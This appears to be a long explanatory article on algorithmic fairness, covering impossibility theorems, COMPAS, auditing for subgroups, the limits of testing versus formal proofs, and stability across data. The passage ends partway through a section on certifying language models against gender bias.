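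$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 20\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 5\%$$

The employer can choose which rate differs between the groups, but at least one must differ. Suppose it sets a false positive rate of 5% in both groups and keeps the predictive value at 80%. It can then select only 25 unqualified people from group A, and so only 100 qualified ones. A qualified applicant would have a 20% chance of being selected in group A and an 80% chance in group B.

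In Broward County, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants if the other two factors had been equal. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders, compared with 52% of white reoffenders. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable for a score with equal predictive values, but the arithmetic doesn't determine its exact size.

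### The general theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

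A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of qualified applicants and $y$ the average score of unqualified ones, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so with base rates of 50% and 20%,

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2$$

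The first equation simplifies to $x + y = 1$ and the second to $x + 4y = 1$. The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified one scores 0. Any two different base rates give the same answer. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the employer distinguish between applicants.

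The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit as a computer.

Later work sorts most group criteria into three families. *Independence* means that scores have the same distribution in both groups, which gives demographic parity at every cut-off. *Separation* means that they have the same distribution among people with the same true outcome, which gives equalized odds at every cut-off. *Sufficiency* means that people with the same score are equally likely to turn out positive in both groups. Calibration is the special case in which that likelihood equals the score. When base rates differ, any two of the three conflict:

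| Combination | Scores that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that predict perfectly |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

The last row is the easiest to prove. Independence means each score is equally common in both groups, and sufficiency means that, at each score, the same share of people are qualified in both groups. If both held, the overall share of qualified people would also be the same in both groups, but the base rates differ.

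### Accepting small gaps

An employer might settle for satisfying the criteria approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give an explicit limit for decisions that come close to both independence and separation:

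$$|TPR - FPR| \leq \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_A - p_B|}$$

The left side is the difference between a qualified person's chance of selection and an unqualified person's, in either group. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect model. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the gap in selection rates, and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates.

Suppose the employer allows 5 percentage points for each. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the limit is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The employer's model achieves 0.60 in group A and 0.75 in group B, so meeting the tolerance would remove about half of the model's ability to tell applicants apart. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, the limit would be 2, which would not rule out any model.

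Calibration and separation behave similarly. Suppose a calibrated score's average differs between groups by at most 5 points, both among reoffenders and among everyone else. Given Broward County's 12-point gap in base rates, Matsui Smola and Smola's bound implies that the score must be within about 41 points of the true outcome (0 or 1) on average. A calibrated score that gave each defendant their group's base rate would miss by 48 to 50 points on average. The requirement is demanding, but it falls far short of perfect prediction. The theorems' practical importance therefore depends on the size of the gap in base rates.

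### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found another way to avoid the impossibility results. Those results apply two criteria to a single output. Many systems have two outputs, a score and a decision based on it, so Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates.

A set of decisions can come from calibrated scores with a common cut-off $c$ exactly when, in each group, at least a share $c$ of the selected people are qualified and less than a share $c$ of the rejected people are. Decisions can meet both conditions and still have equal error rates across groups.

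Here is how it could work for the employer, with a cut-off of 0.5. Group A keeps its true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20%. To match them in group B, the employer randomly picks 128 of the 800 people its model would reject and selects them, and rejects 8 of the 200 it would select. On average, it now selects 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B, which gives the same error rates as in group A. It then assigns these scores:

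| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of those selected | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/320 = 0.50 |
| Score of those rejected | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/680 = 0.06 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and everyone at or above 0.5 is selected. But the employer has equalized the error rates by making worse decisions about group B, where it now selects 160 unqualified people instead of 40. Predictive parity, which the old model satisfied, no longer holds. With a cut-off of 0.6 and no better information about applicants, the method would work only if the employer selected nobody.

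Better information helps because the employer can then improve its predictions for group A instead of worsening those for group B. Reich and Vijaykumar tested this on survey data by simulating a lender that wanted reliable payers to have the same chance of a loan regardless of education. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of reliable payers with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method approved 72.7% of both groups and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. The alternative of leaving out sensitive information lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised losses by 14%.

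They also adjusted the COMPAS scores so that one cut-off gave black and white defendants equal error rates while the scores stayed calibrated. The adjustment required some randomization, so two defendants with the same original score could receive different new ones, and a court would have to justify the difference to the defendant with the higher score.

### Whether equal error rates are a matter of fairness

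These compromises are worth making only if both criteria matter. The philosopher Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that fairness does not require equal false positive rates.

On his account, anyone who decides under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interests through its choice of cut-off. If a mistaken detention is equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same cut-off. Calibration then matters because it makes a given score carry the same risk of a mistake for everyone. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would run a 20% risk of mistakenly detaining each white defendant and a 40% risk for each black defendant.

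If scores are calibrated and base rates differ between groups, a judge would have to use a different cut-off for each group to equalize false positive rates. The judge would then detain one person and release another who was equally likely to be rearrested.

Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them by mistake, and 20 in Section 2, four of them by mistake, so 80% of her Bs are correct in each section. But she wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). A Section 2 student who deserved an A can complain about the mistake, but Long denies that the teacher was unfair to the section. The teacher applied the same standard to every paper, and the rates differ only because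 of what the other students wrote.

He also imagines a program that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a *higher* cut-off for black defendants, which would make it harder for them to get the money.

Chouldechova's work suggests why many people still object to unequal false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating adds 10 months to a sentence, the gap ProPublica found means that black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 2.1 months more on average than white ones. Long could reply that the harm may justify a different cut-off for black defendants, since he accepts that detention may be worse for them and their communities. The justification would then be the harm caused by mistakes, not the difference in base rates.

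The grading example is persuasive partly because it specifies which papers deserve an A. Courts have only arrest records, which may exaggerate the difference between groups. Long agrees that such records can be deeply biased and treats this as a separate fault. His argument therefore counts against the claim that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves, but an auditor can still treat unequal rates as a reason to examine the records and the cut-off.

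Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, question whether fairness always requires calibration. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which normally involves leaving members of a social group worse off than others. In one of their cases, a recommendation system's scores mean different things for two groups, and this is unfair because one group can expect worse results. In another, a decision-maker uses scores with the same defect, but the error rates are equal and neither group ends up worse off. Loi and Heitz conclude that calibration is a requirement in the first case but not in the second, so one example can't settle whether it is required for every use of a score.

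### Why no finite checklist is enough

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model that passes every fairness criterion an employer has chosen will still violate some other criterion whenever the two groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal.

A small example contains the main idea. Applicants take a test with four result bands, and the employer selects the top two.

| Band | Group A | Group B | Difference |
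|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| 4 (highest) | 30% | 20% | +10 |

The last column is a vector, $\delta = (10, -10, -10, 10)$, which describes the whole difference between the groups. A criterion is also a vector, $v$, with one weight for each band. The criterion is satisfied if the products of each weight and the matching difference add up to zero, which means the two vectors are at right angles.

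Demographic parity has the weights $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, because the employer selects the top two bands. The total is $-10 + 10 = 0$, so the model passes. Equal average results have the weights $(1, 2, 3, 4)$, and the total is $10 - 20 - 30 + 40 = 0$, so the model also passes.

Using $\delta$ as the weights gives a criterion that fails whenever the groups differ, because the total is then a sum of squares. Here this amounts to comparing the share of each group in the outer bands, which is 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The difference would matter if the employer later selected only the top band, because the selection rates would become 30% and 20% and the model would fail the four-fifths rule.

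With four bands, one more well-chosen criterion would have detected any difference. But attributes such as income can take infinitely many values, so groups can differ in infinitely many ways. For any finite list of criteria, some pairs of groups satisfy every criterion and still differ. Matsui Smola and Smola use a kernel, a formula for how similar two people's records are, to turn each group's data into a vector with infinitely many dimensions. With a suitable kernel, the vectors are equal only if the groups' data have the same distribution.

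Longer checklists do leave less room. The researchers rank directions by how much people's records vary along them, in both groups together, and show that the best $m$ criteria are the top $m$ directions. The largest difference that can then remain is

$$R\,\lambda_{m+1}^{\,r}$$

where $\lambda_{m+1}$ is the variance along the next direction. The constants $R$ and $r$ limit how much of the difference can lie in directions with little variance. The values $R=2$ and $r=1/2$ work for any two groups. If the variances shrink in proportion to $j^{-\alpha}$, where $j$ is a direction's rank, the worst case shrinks in proportion to $m^{-\alpha r}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $r = 1/2$, for example, doubling the number of criteria halves it. It never reaches zero.

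On real data, reducing the squared length of the difference to 10% of its original value took two criteria for COMPAS, 12 for a US census dataset and 30 for a larger census dataset from California. The length itself was then still about a third of its original value. These criteria are abstract combinations of attributes that no regulator would think of. When the researchers instead required equal averages for one attribute after another on the first census dataset, they needed 34 attributes in column order but only four when they started with the attribute whose averages differed most.

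The theorem proves that a difference between the groups remains. Calling that difference unfair requires a further premise, which is hard to accept in general. The difference is in the applicants' data and doesn't depend on what the model does with them. An employer that replaced its model with a lottery would have the same "residual unfairness". A difference in surname length would also count if the records included it. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision "depends on the application".

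An employer that states which differences matter can often complete the check. For a fixed yes-or-no rule, three comparisons of rates cover both demographic parity and equalized odds. The theorem matters more to someone who publishes a score for others to use, because equal selection rates at any finite number of cut-offs don't guarantee equal rates at another, as the employer found when it raised its standard. The theorem doesn't cover individual or causal definitions.

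### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

A list of groups can be incomplete in the same way as a list of criteria. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A model selects people as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
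| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex yet reject every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this problem when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

No imperfect model can be fair to every possible set of people, because it is unfair to the set it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define, such as "black, female and over 40". They also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 20-point gap for 5% of people counts the same as a 2-point gap for 50%. This weighting keeps the amount of data needed manageable, but it gives small minorities little protection.

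There can still be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching them is equivalent to the well-known learning problem of predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone.

Suppose a model selects half of all applicants, but 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It must then select 45% of everyone else. Someone who guesses "selected" for members of the group and "rejected" for the rest will be right in

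$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 58\%$$

of cases, which is better than the 50% expected from chance. The reverse also holds. If any simple rule on protected attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, form a group with an unusual selection rate.

Computer scientists call the task of finding such a rule when no rule is perfect *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no fast method can always solve it, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary learning programs often do well at problems that are hard in the worst case, so an auditor can train one to predict the decisions. Kearns and colleagues built such an auditor into the training process. A learner repeatedly adjusts the model, and the auditor looks for the group the model treats worst. On data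 about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, the resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large number of groups and still made useful predictions.

If the auditor's program does better than chance on new data, it has found a group that anyone can check. Otherwise, the model may be fair to all the groups, or the program may have missed one that the model treats unfairly.

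## What a passed test and a finished proof each establish

If an auditor searches for a badly treated group and finds none, such a group may still exist. Other checks also establish less than the word "fair" suggests, and writing out each result as a full sentence makes this easier to see.

### Five results in full

An employer that reports on its model's fairness could be making any of these statements:

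1. An audit of a fixed dataset: "The model selected 120 of last year's 200 applicants from group A and 100 of the 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.83."
2. A confidence interval for future cases: "If last year's applicants are a random sample of everyone who will apply, a method that captures the true gap in about 95% of samples puts it between 0.3 and 19.7 points."
3. A sampling-based verdict under a population model: "If applicants follow the distribution $P$, a tool that errs at most once in ten billion runs has found that the ratio is at least 0.8."
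4. An exact proof over a population model: "If applicants follow $P$, the ratio is at least 0.8."
5. A proof over all input pairs: "Whatever else is on the form, changing the protected attribute never changes the decision."

Only the second and third statements contain a probability, and in both it belongs to the method:

$$\Pr[\text{true gap} \in \text{interval}] \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad \Pr[\hat{V} = V] \geq 1-\delta$$

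Here $V$ is the true answer to whether the model meets the specification, and $\hat{V}$ is the tool's answer. Under $P$, the model either meets the specification or it doesn't, so setting $\delta$ at one in ten billion does not mean the model has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being unfair.

| Result | Ranges over | Assumes | How it can be wrong | What a failure gives the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
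| Audit of a dataset | The people in the records | Accurate records | Someone applies it to other people | The actual decisions behind the gap |
| Confidence interval | The population behind the sample | Random sampling, and a population that stays the same | An unlucky sample (about 5% of the time) or a skewed one | An estimated gap with a margin, but no cause |
| Sampling-based verdict | A population model | The population model is right | Unlucky draws (probability at most $\delta$) or a different real population | An estimated ratio, and simulated applicants to examine |
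| Exact proof over a population | A population model | The population model is right, and the tool has no bugs | A different real population | Bounds on the ratio, and the kinds of applicant behind them |
| Proof over all pairs | Every application the form allows | The tool has no bugs and knows which applications are possible | The attribute acts through other fields | A pair of applications that anyone can rerun |

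Even the second row is easy to misapply. Researchers sometimes fit a model to estimate a disparity in the population, then calculate an interval from the model's outputs. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) simulated this with 1,000 training datasets for each setting. The intervals were about right for each fitted model's own disparity. But evaluating the same model on more people could make them less likely to contain the population's disparity, because extra data narrows the interval around the model's value, which may differ from the population's.

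### Exact definitions and exact proofs are separate choices

Asking whether fairness was tested or proved combines two questions. One is whether the specification is informal or exact, and the other is whether the evidence for it comes from samples or deduction.

| | Sampled evidence | Deductive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informal specification | A manager reads 50 rejections and sees nothing unfair | A programmer shows that the code never reads the sex field, and concludes that "sex plays no part" |
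| Exact specification | VeriFair simulates applicants until it can tell whether the ratio is at least 0.8 | FairSquare fills the hiring region with boxes until its bounds settle the same question |

The programmer's deduction is valid, but its conclusion is vague enough to include effects the deduction didn't cover, such as those of a proxy for sex. VeriFair's specification is a formula with one meaning, but its evidence is a large random sample rather than a deduction.

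Some tools mix the two kinds of evidence. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues object to statistical checks because a test sample may be biased or may miss part of the population. Their method works out exactly which inputs a network accepts, but to find how many people those inputs represent, they estimate the population from data, so a biased dataset would distort their weighted results too. They also approximate the probabilities on a grid, multiplying the volume of each accepted piece by the density at one point.

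Suppose experience follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, the network accepts anyone with more than 5 years, and one grid cell runs from 4 to 8 years. Using the density at the middle of the cell, we estimate that 17.4% of people fall in the accepted part, from 5 to 8 years. The true figure is 18.6%. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues consider this loss of precision small, and a finer grid would reduce it. But the result would still be an estimate, while FairSquare gives a bound.

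### Rare violations

Suppose a tester draws $n$ random applications, changes the protected attribute on each, and finds that no decision changes. If a share $p$ of applications would reveal a violation, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

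If 10,000 tests find no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that violations affect fewer than 3 applications in 10,000. An employer that receives a million applications could still have up to 300 whose result depends on the attribute.

Now suppose the true share is one in 100,000. The chance that all 10,000 tests miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$$

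The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A proof over all pairs would rule out violations, or a solver might find one directly if one exists.

The $3/n$ bound also requires test cases to be drawn at random. Tools that search near the decision boundary find more violations per test, but if they find none, the bound doesn't apply because the cases weren't drawn at random.

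Rare violations barely change the rates that group fairness criteria compare. Reversing one decision in 100,000 within a group changes that group's selection rate by 0.001 percentage points. Sampling therefore works much better for testing claims about rates than for testing claims about every individual.

Bastani and colleagues suggest that VeriFair could verify individual fairness if the requirement were only that a random pair of people satisfy the condition with probability at least $1-c$. This is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 60, and the condition permits opposite decisions for people at least one point apart. A random pair violates the condition only when the two scores are less than a point apart and on opposite sides of the mark, which happens once in 10,000 pairs. The pass mark would satisfy the weakened condition with $c$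 at 0.1%, even though someone who scores 59.9 is rejected and someone who scores 60.1 is accepted.

Small tolerances also require many samples. With VeriFair's published margin and a 5% chance of error, proving that violations affect at most one pair in 100,000 would take about 68 billion clean samples. The $3/n$ rule needs 300,000 if the tester fixes that number in advance. VeriFair's margin is much wider because it does not use the fact that no violation has turned up.

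### A valid proof with the wrong specification or population

The postcode rule in the first section would pass a proof over all pairs, even though it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Counting the decisions for 36 applicants from each group would detect that gap about 80% of the time.

Here the specification left out what mattered. In the earlier hiring example, the weak point was the assumed population, because the verdict changed with women's average experience. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked 13 small income classifiers. When they assumed that applicants' attributes were independent of each other, all 13 were fair, but under either of two more realistic populations, seven were unfair.

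They also checked three of these classifiers against a second specification, path-specific fairness, which disregards differences that arise through years of education. All three passed. Two of them, the largest decision tree and the largest linear classifier, had failed demographic parity under the same population. The results may differ partly because the parity rule limits a ratio and the path-specific rule limits a difference. For example, selection rates of 10% and 5% have a ratio of 0.5 but differ by only 5 percentage points.

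Even the choice of outcome to predict can determine how fair a model looks. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined a 1994 census dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. The task is to predict who earns over $50,000. More than 76% of all people in the data did not, compared with more than 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would be right more often for those two groups. A standard model trained on the data was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, which made it look as if it served disadvantaged groups best.

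Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes so they could move the threshold. Moving it changed the measured unfairness substantially, and achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. A proof about the original task would not apply to a lender that cares whether applicants earn $25,000.

### When a method gives up

A verifier that works with bounds needs three possible answers. If $L$ and $U$ are its lower and upper bounds on the ratio and $c$ is the threshold, the University of Pennsylvania lecture defines them like this:

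$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } L \geq c \\ \text{false} & \text{if } U < c \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.8 and bounds of 0.75 and 0.85, the result is "uncertain" because the bounds are still too far apart to show whether the model is fair.

When a verifier runs out of time, the model it was checking may be fair or unfair, so treating "not proved" as "unfair" can lead to serious mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues reran FairSquare on its 39 problems, it ran out of time on four. VeriFair then found three of those models fair and one unfair.

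Extra time helps if the model is merely complicated, but not if the true ratio is exactly at the threshold or the tester has already used all of a fixed set of records.

For proofs over all pairs, a useful report gives separate figures for the share of the input space proved fair, the share with violations and the share left undecided. An unfinished search can be wrongly recorded as a proof, which may have happened with HyFair's certificates for two bank-marketing networks.

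A regulator could still refuse to approve any model without a proof. That would put the burden on the company and favour simple models that are easy to verify. But the regulator would be refusing because the company hadn't shown its model to be fair, which is different from finding that it discriminates.

### From the model to the system in use

A proof covers a mathematical function, but applicants deal with a larger system. Suppose an employer requires 12 years' experience, and its software fills in blank answers with the average for the applicant's sex, 15 years for men and 10 for women. The model that applies the rule never receives anyone's sex, so a proof that it doesn't use sex is correct. Yet if a man and a woman both leave the field blank, only the man meets the requirement. Developers make many such choices before a model runs. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues,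 2025) presents software with three options for missing values alone: drop the whole column, drop the incomplete records, or fill in a standard value.

Rounding can break a proof as well. Take a model that computes

$$x + 0.1g - 0.1g$$

and selects anyone whose total is above 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the group $g$ cancels out and the model is fair. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 digits. If $x$ is 0.3 and $g$ is 0, the total is 0.3 and the computer rejects the applicant. If $g$ is 1, adding and then subtracting 0.1 from left to right gives 0.30000000000000004, and the computer selects them. Few real applicants will be that close to a cut-off, but a claim about every input has to include them.

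Developers also add components that run after the model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used tool that sets separate cut-offs for each group. Repeated runs gave different results even though Narla had fixed the random seeds of the underlying models. The tool made some decisions randomly, using its own seed, which Narla had not set. A proof about the underlying model would not have covered those decisions.

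Engineers can extend a proof to cover the whole program, from the raw application form to the final cut-off, including the computer's actual arithmetic. They can't do the same for a recruiter who overrules the result, so they still have to test the final decisions to check the recruiter's effect.

### New samples and retrained models

All five results depend on how well the checked cases match later ones, and several experiments have measured how much fairness figures change. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. They did this once with a fixed model and once with a new model trained on every sample. The measured gaps varied widely, especially for home-equity loans. Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error. With 500 people per group and selection rates near 50%, about one measured gap in 20 will be more than 6 percentage points from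 the true one, even if the model never changes.

Simson and colleagues tested whether methods for making models fairer give consistent results. They applied seven methods and an uncorrected baseline to 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes, with five random splits of each, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many of the corrections changed the fairness measures by no more than 0.01. Gaps in selection rates ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range, but this range covers very different datasets and doesn't show how much any one model's result varies.

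*FairPrep* (2019) suggests that earlier studies may have found such unstable results partly because they hadn't tuned their baseline models properly. Tuning can make the models more consistent, but it can't remove sampling error. The paper's experiment used records of 1,000 German borrowers, with 200 held back for testing. Even if those 200 people were split equally between two groups, with selection rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between the groups' rates would be about 14 percentage points.

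Randomness in training can matter even when the data stay the same. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model with six different random seeds and measured a normalised gap between ethnic groups. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.108. The difference between two runs varies more than either run does, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so two systems trained once each must differ by more than

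$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.108 \approx 0.30$$

before the difference exceeds what the seed alone could produce. With only six runs behind it, this figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) found almost no such variation in a system for identifying struggling students. In a test on about 42,000 students, the figures for each gender and residency group were identical across 20 seeds. The step that used randomness was a logistic regression, a simple model that normally has a single best solution, so changing the seed had little effect. The results were stable but far from equal, with a false positive rate of 77% for international students and 44% for domestic students in every run.

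A group figure can also stay stable while decisions about individuals vary from one training run to another. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that arbitrary decisions are so common that fairness measures may have little practical value. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that models trained on different samples disagree so much about some people that the decisions are effectively arbitrary. If 52 of 100 retrained models would select an applicant and 48 would reject her, her result depends on which one the employer deployed, yet all 100 might satisfy demographic parity. The thesis proposes combining many models and giving no decision when they disagree too much. Group measures still seem to have some value, because an employer uses one particular model, and its selection rates are real even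 if another training run would have selected different people.

Corrections for unfairness don't always work on new data either. Narla applied the cut-off tool in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. The tool reduced the gap in selection rates in nine of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, and increased it in three of the four where it had been below 5. In the other five large-gap cases, the tool also reduced the gap when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data that the model hadn't trained on. Four small-gap cases are too few to support a general rule, but a correction chosen on training data needs to be checked on other data.

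### Other places and later years

The best-known evidence on how fairness varies by place comes from Ding and colleagues, who built 255 datasets for each of five prediction tasks, one for each of the 50 US states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. For predicting income, a model that satisfied demographic parity by race in one state could violate it in another, and the direction of the change was unpredictable. Adjusting the cut-offs to correct this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others.

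They also compared one national correction with separate corrections in each state. Without correction, the national model predicted a high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. The national correction cut this gap to 0.3 points, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. Correcting each state separately gave a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction, with 80.2% accuracy. Both approaches look fair nationally, but opposite gaps in different states can cancel out and leave a national gap near zero.

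A result from Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, helps explain why parity fails to transfer. Suppose a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, and the second group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population. The overall selection rate is

$$0.8(1-\pi) + 0.4\pi = 0.8 - 0.4\pi$$

which falls from 80% to 40% as $\pi$ rises from 0 to 1. The gap between the groups stays at 40 points throughout. So if states differed only in their racial mix, a model's demographic parity gap would be the same in all of them. The large differences that Ding and colleagues found must come mainly from differences *within* each group, such as in education or occupation. Taturyan and colleagues offer guarantees for every mix of groups, but only if the people within each group stay the same, so these guarantees wouldn't cover such differences.

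*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) used the same family of census data to predict who has public health insurance. It trained models in California and tested them in eight states. Three standard fairness methods gave almost the same results as an uncorrected model in every state. The paper's own method was fairer by one measure in all eight when race was the protected attribute. With sex as the attribute, it had the best predictive performance in five states but not in Florida, Georgia or Texas, where the populations are very different from the rest.

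Ding and colleagues trained income models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap barely changed, with or without a fairness correction. The test covers only five years, and national figures could hide local changes that cancel out.

The racial gap persisted in newer and larger datasets. In the 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. A model trained on 2018 data, with about 32 times as many records, had a gap of 14.8 points. The gaps aren't strictly comparable, because both models used a threshold of $50,000, which was worth considerably less in 2018.

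## Can language models be certified as unbiased?

The models discussed so far read a form with fixed fields and return a score or a decision. A language model reads and writes free text, so it is less obvious what to compare. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for two imaginary people. It called Kelly "warm and amiable" and Joseph a "natural leader and role model". Many readers would see a gender stereotype in these descriptions, even though neither letter rejects the person it describes.

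The attribute swap, $f(x,g) = f(x,g')$, is hard to apply to a language model. The input has no column for $g$. A person's sex, for example, may show in a name, a pronoun or a mention of a wife. There is also no agreed population of prompts, and the number of possible prompts is enormous. The model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. Someone must also judge whether two answers differ in a way that matters. Sometimes they should differ, for instance when a man and a woman each ask how to prepare for becoming a parent.

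### A proof that works on word vectors

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A verifier can bound these numbers much as it did the interview scores. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) use such bounds to prove that replacing gendered words cannot change a model's answer. They turned US census records into sentences and trained models to predict from each sentence whether the person earned more than $50,000. The output is yes or no, so no judge is needed.

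They first trained the vectors so that gendered counterparts, such as "man" and "woman", lie very close together. For two words at distance $d$, the training penalty is $\alpha d$ if they are counterparts and $\max(0, m-d)$ if they are unrelated, so training also pushes unrelated words at least $m$ apart. They then fixed the vectors and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on top of them.

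To check a sentence, the verifier lets every number in every word's vector change by up to $\varepsilon$ and computes bounds on the network's output. It searches for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which it can prove that the answer stays the same. If every gendered counterpart lies within that distance, no combination of replacements can change the answer, and the verifier certifies the sentence.

Suppose the vectors for "male" and "female" are (0.5000, 0.2000) and (0.5002, 0.1999). The largest difference in any position is 0.0002. If the verifier can prove that the answer stays the same when each position of the "male" vector changes by up to 0.0004, that range includes "female" and the proof succeeds. If it can prove this only for changes up to 0.0001, the sentence remains undecided.

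The bounds use zonotopes, shapes that represent how quantities change together, much as symbolic intervals do for smaller networks. But zonotopes can only approximate some of a transformer's operations, and the error can build up from one block of the network to the next.

The fairness score is the share of test sentences that earn a certificate. A model with eight blocks scored 90% on 50 sentences, and one with ten blocks scored 12%, although both predicted income with 88% accuracy. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model is unfair or only harder to verify, because their method, though sound, may fail to certify a fair model, and they count both cases as failures. Running the larger model on reworded versions of the 44 uncertified sentences could help, since a single changed answer would prove that gendered words affect its predictions.

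The 90% result also comes from a narrow test. The researchers had built the vectors to make gendered words nearly indistinguishable, which developers of general-purpose models don't normally do. They describe the 50 sentences both as held-out data and as part of the training set, so the score may not hold for new sentences. They also left out BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than today's chatbots, because verifying it would take too much computation.

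### A certificate from sampled answers

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, avoid the network's internals altogether. Their tool, LLMCert-B, only sends prompts and reads the answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The specification needs a distribution $\Delta$ of prompt sets, a bias detector $D$ and a language model $L$. The prompts in a set are identical except for the group they name. The certificate bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias in the answers to a random set:

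$$p = \Pr_{P \sim \Delta}\big[D(L(P_1), \ldots, L(P_s)) = 0\big]$$

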